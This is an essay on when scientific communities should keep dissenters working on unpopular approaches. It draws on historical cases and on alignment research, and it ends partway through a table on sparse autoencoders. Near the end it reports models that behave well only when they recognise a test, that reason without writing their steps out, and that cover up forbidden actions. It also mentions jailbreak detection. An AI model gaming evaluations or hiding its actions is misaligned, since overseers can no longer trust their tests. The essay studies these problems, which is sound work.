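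Detecting the five-point advantage takes 31 person-years regardless of the group's size. That is about three years of work for an entire group of ten, but less than four months for a group of 100. A large community can therefore test several unpopular approaches at once, while a small one may have to choose which to test or accept weaker evidence.

A small group could follow the allocation formula by starting with no dissenters and dividing only after a fruitless period, but its members would have to agree that the period was fruitless. Kitcher assumes that people recognise a correct answer, which makes agreement easy, but a field without a shared measure of success may go on seeing progress in an approach that has failed. Starting with no dissenters is safest when the group has set a date for reconsidering and agreed beforehand what would count as failure. Without these safeguards, one or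 two dissenters may be worth more than the formula implies, because they keep up knowledge of the rival approach and have a reason to check whether the favoured one is working.

Making trials easier to run would help more than adding dissenters. One person who can run 60 informative trials a year provides as much evidence as three people who each run 20, while using 10% of a ten-person group instead of 30%. The allocation formula supports the same conclusion. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the best minority size in a group of ten from zero to about three, because the favoured approach then needs fewer people.

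### Minorities that change a convention

Two published figures, 10 and 25 per cent, measure how large a determined minority must be to change what everyone else does, not how many dissenters a community needs.

The 10 per cent figure comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). In their model, people hold opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step a random speaker voices one of her opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds it, both drop any other opinion. Otherwise, the listener adds it to her own. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority who hold A and never change. When the minority is below about 10 per cent, the time until everyone adopts A grows exponentially with the size of the population, so in a large population B effectively survives. Above 10 per cent, the time grows only with the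 logarithm of the population's size, and A soon takes over.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar idea with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, random pairs named a pictured face, earning money if they chose the same name and losing money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the experimenters began to use another. In the five groups where these people made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the other members were. In one pair of groups, the group that adopted the new name had only one more person working for the experimenters than the group that did not.

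Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal value and that their results do not agree with predictions of 10 per cent. In their own model, the threshold rises when people remember more past interactions. Other work has found even larger differences:

- Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found that very active communicators can change a consensus with a tenth as many people as a randomly chosen minority, but that partisan divisions make it harder.
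- In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of AI language models needed a larger minority to give up a name they were inclined to favour. One model's groups abandoned a disfavoured name with no committed minority at all.
- *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites a model in which the threshold depends on how people meet in groups.

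These thresholds don't measure a minority's ability to find the truth. The faces being named have no correct names, and Xie and colleagues' model contains no evidence and treats both opinions alike. In that model, a minority of 15 per cent would win whether it was right or wrong, because the only permanent outcome is for everyone to agree with the people who refuse to change their minds.

How much evidence dissenters produce depends on how many trials they run, not on their share of the community. In a community of 100, a minority of 25 would complete the 616 trials in about 15 months. In a community of 12, the same share is three people, who would need ten years. Three dissenters in a community of 100 would also need ten years, although they are far below either threshold.

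The thresholds may still matter after the dissenters have their results. Three people with a convincing record can persuade the other 97 if colleagues share the data and act on it. But if colleagues mainly want to do what those around them do, as in Weatherall and O'Connor's model of conformity, the dissenters may be right and still be too few to change anyone's choice.

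## Historical cases of early closure and of dissent that lasted too long

Philosophers often illustrate these models with the history of peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the small intestine. For most of the twentieth century, doctors mainly blamed stomach acid. They now attribute most ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and cure them with antibiotics. Researchers had proposed a bacterial cause by 1875, more than a century before the profession accepted it.

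### Peptic ulcers: whether one study closed the question

In Zollman's account, the theory that acid causes stomach ulcers and the theory that bacteria do both had supporters until the 1950s. Several researchers had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans and other mammals before 1900, and a few doctors later reported success treating ulcers with antibiotics. Then in 1954 Eddy Palmer, a leading American gastroenterologist, examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. He concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. Zollman thinks work on bacteria collapsed because so many people read and believed this study, although nobody had behaved unreasonably. If he is right, the case is a real example of the harm his simulations attribute to widely shared results.

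Palmer missed the bacteria because the stain he used to examine tissue under a microscope showed its structure well but *H. pylori* poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who identified the bacterium around 1980, used a silver stain. Zollman thinks silver would have been an odd choice in the 1950s, because laboratories mostly used it for nerve tissue and for organisms nobody expected in the stomach. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, judge Palmer more harshly, because syphilis researchers routinely used silver to find spirochetes, a type of spiral bacterium. Palmer described his study in its title as one of stomach spirochetes, and he cited a 1940 paper by Freedberg and Barron, who had found such bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed the need for silver.

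Šešelja and Straßer conclude that the bacterial theory deserved further work in the 1950s. They ask only whether its supporters could answer the main objections and still had promising experiments to run, a lower bar than whether the theory was probably true. They also draw the opposite lesson about communication, arguing that information flowed too poorly, since a published warning about the stain should have weakened everyone's confidence in Palmer's result.

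Both readings assume that researchers were still working on bacteria in 1954. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely listed it among others. The letters "acid" appeared in 145. A broader search of the PubMed database gave these numbers of papers:

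| Term appearing with "peptic ulcer" | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Words beginning "bacter" | 10 | 13 |
| Words beginning "antibiotic" | 2 | 8 |
| Words beginning "acid" | 71 | 136 |
| "Vagotomy" (an operation that reduces acid) | 234 | 205 |
| All papers on peptic ulcer | 2,579 | 3,251 |

Bacteria appear in about 0.4 per cent of the papers both before and after Palmer's study, and most of the ten earlier papers were not about bacteria as a cause. The search covers only English-language work and starts in 1943, so it can't date the decline, but it makes Palmer's study an unlikely cause. Radomski and colleagues add that wide circulation also exposes a flawed study to more critics, and that they know of no other historical case in which a community dropped a good theory mainly because a misleading result spread widely.

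They find several more likely causes. Early in the century, Fenton Turck and Edward Rosenow blamed different kinds of bacteria, and other laboratories could not reproduce their results. Rosenow also thought the infection began in the teeth, tonsils or sinuses, and recommended surgically removing the infected parts, a treatment critics had discredited by 1940. Meanwhile, treatments based on the acid theory worked, at least for a time. From 1943 the surgeon Lester Dragstedt cut the nerve that stimulates acid secretion, and his operation remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. The wartime rise in ulcers among soldiers also drew attention to stress.

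The case is therefore more like the problems with interacting choices than the choice between two drugs. "Bacteria cause ulcers" was a family of hypotheses, and a researcher could get results only by combining the right organism with the right stain and, later, the right mixture of drugs. Turck and Rosenow tested the wrong hypotheses, and their failures counted as evidence against the whole family.

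### A dissenter with a treatment and no trial

John Lykoudis (d. 1980), a general practitioner in a small Greek town, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958. *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, an essay by the physician Kimball Atwood on Science-Based Medicine, draws its account of him from a sympathetic biography. Lykoudis patented a pill containing three antibacterial drugs and vitamin A. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results, but his surviving notes do not record how each patient fared. In 1966 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper. The Greek drug authority repeatedly refused to approve the pill, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas for distributing an unapproved medicine and advertising his method.

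In 1967 he had asked the health minister for a trial in which professors at a state hospital would give 50 patients his pill and 50 the usual treatment. The government refused. A year of observing those patients would probably have shown whether the pill had a large effect. Suppose 84 per cent of conventionally treated patients relapsed within a year, the rate Marshall later found where the infection persisted, and the pill reduced this to 50 per cent. A standard test on 100 patients would then detect the difference about 96 per cent of the time. Nobody knows whether the pill worked that well.

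Atwood thinks the authorities treated Lykoudis unfairly but had good reasons for doubt. Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacteria, and when regulators asked which organism he was treating, he could not make a strong case for any. Antibiotics also have side effects, and doctors had other treatments that healed ulcers. These are reasons to withhold approval, but they do not explain why the authorities refused a trial, which would have cost little and produced the evidence the regulators said they lacked. The refusal fits the mechanism of exclusion better than the fine does. The authorities did not stop Lykoudis from treating patients, but they denied him the comparison group that would have made his results informative to others.

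### How quickly the evidence changed minds

Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed the bacteria in 1979 in biopsies that doctors had taken for other reasons. Flexible endoscopes, which let doctors take stomach samples safely, had only recently become common. Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981. In a study of 100 patients, they found the bacterium in all 13 with ulcers of the upper gut and in 77 per cent of those with stomach ulcers, but also in half of the people with normal stomachs. According to Science-Based Medicine, the laboratory threw out its first 34 cultures of the bacterium after two days, and colonies appeared on the 35th only because it was left undisturbed over a five-day Easter break.

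The Australian Gastroenterological Society rejected Marshall's talk in 1983, and *The Lancet* published his paper in 1984 despite negative reviews. He had more success with microbiologists, who were not attached to the acid theory and could look for the bacterium themselves. Marshall then drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

The experiments that persuaded most specialists came later. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84 per cent of patients who still had the infection and 21 per cent of those who had lost it. In an Austrian trial in 1993, the rates were 85 and 2 per cent. A panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in February 1994, ten years after the *Lancet* paper but only one year after the Austrian trial.

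Atwood has called the story that the medical profession ostracised Marshall a myth, and the dates support him. Before 1988, Marshall and Warren's evidence was a correlation and one volunteer who had fallen ill. Doctors could already heal more than 90 per cent of ulcers with drugs that reduced acid, although the ulcers usually came back. The profession then took six years to move from the first controlled trial to a formal recommendation, which is not obviously slow. The more harmful delay came in the preceding decades, when almost nobody was looking for a bacterial cause.

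Some dissent has continued despite the agreement. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, published in 2026, argues that the evidence shows only an association between infection and ulcers. This objection would have been strong in 1984, but it is much weaker now because removing the bacterium makes ulcers less likely to return.

### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network. It multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added the results and output "yes" if the total exceeded a threshold. Most other AI researchers preferred to program computers with explicit symbols and rules. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of that approach, proved that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights could not learn certain simple tasks.

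A standard example is a network that must answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Its weights are v and w, and its threshold is t. It must answer "yes" to either input alone, so v and w must both be greater than t. It must answer "no" when both are off, so t cannot be negative. But then v + w is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the network wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on.

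Adding a second layer removes this obstacle, but nobody at the time had a good general method for training one. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not help, but they called this an intuitive judgement and said that checking it was an important research problem. Many people still took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later article, Olazaran attributes the "official" reading of *Perceptrons* to symbolic AI's emergence as an institution with its own system for distributing money and authority. Researchers in the area continued to interpret the book's results in more than one way. Papert's essay *One AI or Many?*, available on The Daily Papert, retells the quarrel as a fairy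 tale in which the symbolic approach wants all the funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

A few researchers carried on, mostly from positions outside AI. Stephen Grossberg in Boston worked as a mathematician, James Anderson at Brown University studied memory, and Bernard Widrow at Stanford used similar methods to filter signals. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan had university posts far from the American funders, and Kunihiko Fukushima worked for Japan's public broadcaster. They could so continue without persuading the people who had rejected the approach. Olazaran argues that the losers of a closed controversy either accept the winners' view or continue in relative isolation, and that their case becomes harder to make as others build on the accepted result.

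The blog 37 Steps describes what this was like in pattern recognition, where multilayer networks took almost 25 years to return. Speakers had to say whether they had read Minsky and Papert. Engineers in the field had good alternative methods and welcomed a reason to avoid a complicated one.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training neural networks with several layers. It measures the error in the network's output, works backwards layer by layer to calculate how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, when few people were looking for one. Neural networks later fell out of favour again and regained lasting support only after 2012, when a large network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Almost all leading AI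 systems now use neural networks.

Here the controversy closed through defunding, helped by people reading more into the proof than Minsky and Papert had shown. Olazaran goes further and argues that technical superiority results from closing a controversy and so cannot cause the closure. His argument fits the closure better than the reopening, since backpropagation solved problems that critics had used against the approach. It is also uncertain how much the early closure set the field back. More researchers might have developed backpropagation a decade sooner, but its most impressive results needed computers and datasets that nobody had in the 1970s.

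### Continental drift and standards of good work

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single land mass and drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines and rock formations, fossils of the same land animals and plants on both sides of oceans, and traces of glaciers in places that are now hot. Most geologists believed the continents were fixed, and many explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk.

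In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Naomi Oreskes argues that Wegener's inability to explain what moved the continents, the reason textbooks often give, does not adequately explain why geologists rejected drift. Geologists accepted other events, such as ice ages, before they knew the cause. By the end of the 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had also suggested that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust caused drift, an idea that resembles the modern explanation.

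Oreskes finds that resistance to continental drift was strongest in the United States and traces it to ideas about how to do geology. American geologists had learned to consider several hypotheses at once and to let a theory emerge from observations. Wegener started from his theory and gathered support for it, which looked to them like advocacy. Drift also conflicted with their account of how the crust floats on denser rock, which had worked very well in surveying. On this view, their rejection of drift was reasonable by their own standards. Geologists elsewhere, who held these standards less firmly, were more willing to consider drift.

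Whether the Americans should have stopped working on drift is a separate question. Šešelja and Erik Weber argued in 2012 that drift was worth pursuing in the early twentieth century and that it was irrational to treat it otherwise. A few people did pursue it. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit travelled to South America in 1923, with money from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, and found detailed similarities between the rocks there and those at home. Wegener hoped that repeated measurements of Greenland's longitude would show the movement directly. His figures implied that Greenland moved by metres a year, but the real rate is a few centimetres, far less than the error in his instruments.

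Most of the decisive evidence came from people who were not trying to defend Wegener. After the Second World War, the US Navy paid for surveys of the ocean floor, partly because it needed to know where submarines could hide. Instruments towed behind ships recorded stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that molten rock rises at undersea ridges, is magnetised in the direction of the earth's field as it cools, and moves outwards on both sides. Because the field occasionally reverses, the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Surveys in the next few years found this pattern, and by about 1968, 56 years after Wegener's proposal, most earth scientists accepted that continents move.

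Continental drift was rejected because of a clash of standards, which limited what a persistent minority could have done. Another geologist like du Toit would have brought back more matching rocks, which American geologists already had ways of explaining. A new source of data reopened the question in the ulcer case too, and the person who first saw its importance had not been a long-standing dissenter. Only neural networks owed their return mainly to people who had kept working on them.

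### Tobacco: doubt that outlived the evidence

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that only 2 of 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other diseases. At first, scientists could reasonably disagree about the explanation. Ronald Fisher, a leading statistician and a paid adviser to the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer.

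Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959. Suppose smoking is harmless, and the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by r. If a share s of smokers and a smaller share n of non-smokers carry it, smokers will have

(1 + s(r − 1)) / (1 + n(r − 1))

times the risk of non-smokers. This can never exceed s/n, however large r is. Smokers had about nine times the risk, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among them, and nobody had found anything of the kind. Fisher's dissent had helped science, because it led to a test that his hypothesis failed.

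In January 1954, tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers that questioned the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer and promised research. The organisation they set up for this funded a lot of genuine science, much of it on causes of disease other than smoking. An internal document from 1969 described doubt as the industry's product. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Philip Morris did not publicly acknowledge the scientific consensus until 1999.

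By then scientists had agreed for at least 35 years, so the doubt cannot have helped keep a neglected hypothesis under test. The companies aimed it at smokers and legislators, as in the models of propaganda. Scientists could not have ended it by refusing to publish or employ the dissenters, because the companies had their own money and access to newspapers.

### AIDS denial: dissent that reached a government

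Peter Duesberg had been a respected cancer virologist at Berkeley before he argued, in 1987, that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. He later blamed recreational drugs and AZT, the first drug against the virus. He mostly reinterpreted other people's data instead of producing his own, so his dissent was largely in speech. The National Institutes of Health did not renew his main grant, but journals kept publishing some of his papers, and other scientists replied in detail.

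One of the clearest tests compared people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from contaminated blood products with those who had not. Sarah Darby and colleagues reported in 1995 that British patients with severe haemophilia but no HIV died at a steady rate of 8 per 1,000 a year. Among those with HIV, the rate had risen to 81 per 1,000 by 1991–92. Both groups had the same disease and had received similar treatment, so recreational drugs could not plausibly explain a tenfold difference.

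Almost no specialists agreed with Duesberg, but President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa invited him and other sceptics onto an advisory panel in 2000. Mbeki's government delayed giving people antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus, and approved a national treatment programme only in late 2003. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) compared the number of people who received the drugs with the number South Africa could feasibly have treated, using neighbouring countries as a guide. They estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005 and that 35,000 babies were born with HIV as a result. The economist Nicoli Nattrass compared the country with its Western Cape province, which had introduced the drugs earlier, and estimated that 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 could have been avoided.

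Both estimates depend on how fast the rest of the country could have expanded treatment. But they came from different comparisons and were similar, and even a third of either would be a catastrophe. The harm came through the link between dissenters and decision-makers. Scientists had tested the claim, answered it and stopped funding its main advocate, but none of this protected patients once a president had found the argument for himself.

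### The dissenters nobody remembers

Stories like Marshall's are a poor guide to how often dissenters are right. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, lists the inevitable resistance of the medical establishment among the hallmarks of revolutionary research. Research that is wrong also meets resistance, so resistance can't be used to distinguish the two.

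Suppose 100 scientists keep rejecting their field's consensus and five are right. If historians and journalists remember 80 per cent of those who were right and 2 per cent of those who were wrong, the record will contain four vindicated dissenters and about two mistaken ones. A reader would conclude that two dissenters in three are right, when the true share is one in 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody has counted scientific dissenters reliably enough to calculate the real ones.

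Atwood describes a useful case to compare with Lykoudis's, that of Nicholas Gonzalez, a New York physician who treated cancer with diet, pancreatic enzymes and coffee enemas. Like Lykoudis, he relied on patients' testimony, clashed with regulators, found political allies and asked for a proper trial. Gonzalez got his trial, a study of 55 people with pancreatic cancer published in 2010. Patients on his regimen survived for a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those on chemotherapy. Because patients chose their own treatment, other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap, but the result does not support his claims. Before the two men's treatments were tested, an observer would have had trouble telling which man was more likely to be right.

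Bacterial theories have a similar record. Science-Based Medicine notes that researchers found infectious causes for Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease and AIDS within a few years of the ulcer discovery. But researchers searched for three decades with much better instruments and found no infectious cause for sarcoidosis or rheumatoid arthritis, which had also looked promising. Early in the twentieth century, some psychiatrists decided that bacteria caused insanity and removed patients' teeth, tonsils and colons.

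The record also lacks cases of early closure that were never corrected. Historians can identify an abandoned idea as a good one only if somebody later revived it. If a community is still locked in to a wrong choice, its members believe they chose correctly, and so does everyone who writes their history. Because famous cases exaggerate how often dissenters are right and leave out these uncorrected errors, they can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

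### Evidence from whole fields

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cases without knowing how they turned out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) starts from a list of nearly 13,000 elite life scientists, 452 of whom died while still active in research. It compares their subfields with similar ones whose elite scientists survived. The timing of a death has little to do with the state of a subfield, so later differences probably result from the death.

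After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published about 20 per cent less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more and made up for the decline within five years. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield and were not the star's established rivals.

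The stars rarely seem to have kept outsiders away directly, since few of them were editing journals or sitting on grant panels when they died. Outsiders apparently chose not to challenge a dominant figure, and they stayed away even after the death if the subfield was close-knit or the star's collaborators held such positions. A count of rejected papers or cancelled grants would miss this kind of dissent because it never begins. The study is limited as evidence about error, because citations measure influence rather than truth and the stars may have been right about most things. An increase of 8 per cent also suggests that the stars narrowed their subfields without closing them.

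Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2019) measured accuracy more directly in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*. They took 51,292 published claims that a particular drug or chemical raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene, and checked them against a large programme of automated experiments. Claims made in only one paper agreed with the experiments 19 per cent more often than chance, and claims made in several papers 45.5 per cent more often. If chance agreement is about 50 per cent, the two groups of claims agreed with the experiments roughly 60 and 73 per cent of the time.

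They then examined 2,493 claims that had at least two published findings. Claims were more likely to hold up when separate teams had reached them in different ways than when the supporting papers shared authors and used similar methods. The earlier calculation about dissenters who share one setup suggests the same pattern.

The study compares existing communities, so something else about centralised ones could explain part of the difference. Its experiments also used particular types of cell, and some claims that failed in those may be true in others. It supports Zollman's effect only indirectly, because centralisation here mainly means that the same people *produce* many of the results, whereas the harm in Zollman's simulations comes from everyone *reading* the same results. Having independent teams repeat important work could therefore reduce the problem Danchev and colleagues found, even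 if the field still shared every result.

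## How far the alignment community meets the models' conditions

In the simulations, a community is most likely to abandon a good approach when it is small, shares every result and has little data on options that are nearly equal. Pressure to conform and dependence on a few employers or funders make this more likely. For alignment research, there are published figures on some of these conditions but only rough estimates or anecdotes about others.

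### How many people work on each approach

The forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. These figures include people working on security and robustness as well as alignment. Staff numbers had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate the total would reach between 750 and 800 by December 2026.

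The count covers organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses academics who do similar work under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. It lists 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought the company's safety team had more than 40. Fellowship programmes are likely to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of staff counted.

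The whole field is large by the models' standards. Zollman's groups had three to ten members, and at his settings a fully connected group of 100 found the better option in more than 99 per cent of runs. But an approach survives in these models only if somebody is testing it, and some approaches have very few people. On the post's list, active groups working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, have eight people in total. Groups working on AI control, the effort to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned, have 11. Interpretability groups, which study what happens inside neural networks, have about 120. The true numbers are higher, because the post lists each organisation under a single subject and large organisations listed under other subjects do some of this work too.

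In the earlier calculation, detecting a five-point advantage took about 31 person-years at 20 informative trials per person per year. The table applies that figure to these groups.

| Group | People | Time to complete the test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 8 | 4 years |
| AI control | 11 | Just under 3 years |
| Interpretability | About 120 | 3 months |
| All technical AI safety | About 620 | Under 3 weeks |

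Agent foundations researchers mostly prove theorems, so the first row only shows what their group size would mean if they could run such trials. The allocation formula gives a similar contrast between small and large groups. If two approaches have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 of being workable, a research programme of eight people should put someone on the less likely one only if a single person would have at least a 16 per cent chance of succeeding with it, assuming it can work. For the whole field of 620, the threshold is 0.2 per cent, so the formula supports dissent across the field in some cases where it would not within a single programme.

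*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) went through every alignment preprint and every Alignment Forum post from that year, though each entry got only about two hours of work. Its *Reverse engineering* entry estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on taking neural networks apart to see how they function. The review puts 30 to 60 people on "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims for tools that are useful even if nobody fully understands the network. Under evaluation research, it lists 34 papers on testing what models can do, but only six on whether they have dangerous knowledge of biological and chemical weapons.

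### Employers and funders

The UK AI Security Institute, Apart Research, Anthropic, the evaluation group METR and Google DeepMind together employ about a third of the 620 people. More than half the organisations on the list have five people or fewer. A researcher who loses one job can therefore apply elsewhere, but perhaps few of the other employers can give her what her work requires. If she needs access to a company's unreleased models, she may have only three or four possible employers.

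The funding figures are much weaker. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* puts annual funding at $150 million to $400 million for about 1,100 people, 500 of whom work on governance. The resulting $136,000 to $364,000 per person is plausible, but a language model wrote the summary, and its upper funding estimate is more than twice the lower one.

For a dissenter, the number of funders matters less than how many of them decide independently. Suppose five funders each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly dropping an approach. If they decide independently, the chance that all five drop it is 0.03 per cent. If they all follow the same advisers, it is 20 per cent, the same as with one funder. Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment funders rely on the same advice.

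Some people move between funders and employers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving Open Philanthropy, long one of the field's main funders, to work on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. At Open Philanthropy he had led a team that investigated the beliefs behind the foundation's priorities, including those about AI. One career is not enough to tell how common such moves are, but they are one way funders and companies can come to share assumptions.

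### Who works with whom, and who reads whom

The best network data come from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They examined how separate AI safety research (on matters such as misaligned goals and catastrophic risk) is from AI ethics research (on fairness, accountability and present harms). They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

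Among these authors, 83.1 per cent of links joined two people in the same camp. If people chose co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would be about 51 per cent. The share was 73.5 per cent for links involving a safety author and 68.2 per cent for links involving an ethics author. The overall share is higher than either because a link between the camps counts against both of them but appears only once in the total. For every link between camps, there are about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, which gives

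(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1 per cent

The fit is so exact that the calculation probably includes only two kinds of author. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network, or 51 per cent, had published on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out of the measure or assigned them to a camp. If they left them out, the 83.1 per cent figure exaggerates the separation, because these people are the most likely to connect the two sides.

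The existing connections between camps depend on few people. Five per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of these connections, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the same-camp share to 90.7 per cent.

Co-authorship differs from connectivity in Zollman's sense, because researchers can read work by people they would never write a paper with. The study excludes preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears, and it does not compare factions within alignment. The study is more relevant to models such as Weatherall and O'Connor's, in which close-knit groups can stay divided because their members want to agree with those closest to them.

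Within a single programme, results probably reach nearly everyone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors at more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and MIT. Researchers also share unfinished work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. Sharing this fast makes errors easy to catch, but one discouraging result can also reach every potential tester within days.

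Results that companies keep private are an exception. If each company shares all its results internally but publishes only its successes, outsiders may keep working on an approach that insiders have already found useless.

### How quickly a wrong approach shows itself

Feedback now comes much faster on some alignment problems than on others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that look for ways to train a model out of a fault such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and scores it on public benchmarks. Across ten faults, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. At half an hour per trial, the 616 trials that would have taken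 31 person-years need 13 days of training on a single processor.

Chen and colleagues contrast these faults with problems that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. No objective benchmark can show whether a method for these problems worked, so flawed human judgement may let errors through. Research on the faults has something close to a paradigm, with shared tests, an accepted measure of progress and work that a newcomer or a machine can pick up. Research on the hard-to-supervise problems is still pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense.

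Good scores on a shared test can also mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that when Anthropic tested its model Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so Anthropic's researchers altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested.

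Suppose an aligned model always passes a test, while a misaligned one passes only when it recognises the test, which happens 90 per cent of the time. One pass then multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by only 1.1. Ten passes multiply the odds by 2.9 if the misaligned model recognises each test independently, but still by only 1.1 if it recognises either all ten or none.

Anthropic's interpretability team describes another reason for slow feedback. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a method works in only two contexts out of ten, it will look successful however many times researchers test it in those two. One test in a context chosen at random from the ten would expose the problem 80 per cent of the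 time. So the number of tests may matter less than whether somebody tests the method in contexts its supporters did not consider.

Some feedback is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers who rely on reading what a model writes may learn less from each trial as models improve. But alignment researchers can now argue from real cases as well as imagined ones. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey's team now investigates why.

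### The reassessment of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research provides a well-documented example of a change of direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one using components called latents. It has many latents but uses only a few at each moment. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to a concept people can understand, and many took up the method from late 2023.

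It was hard to judge whether sparse autoencoders worked, because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to compare the latents with. Researchers could measure how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the original activity and how few latents it needed, and they kept improving on both. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that better reproduction may not mean better performance on tasks people care about.

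In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of sparse autoencoders that did not depend on any theory of concepts. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually be useful for ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The task was to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised with "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples and uses the model's internal activity directly. The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen.

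| Method | Training examples | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One latent | Could not learn the task | Much worse |
| About 20 latents | Learned the task | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

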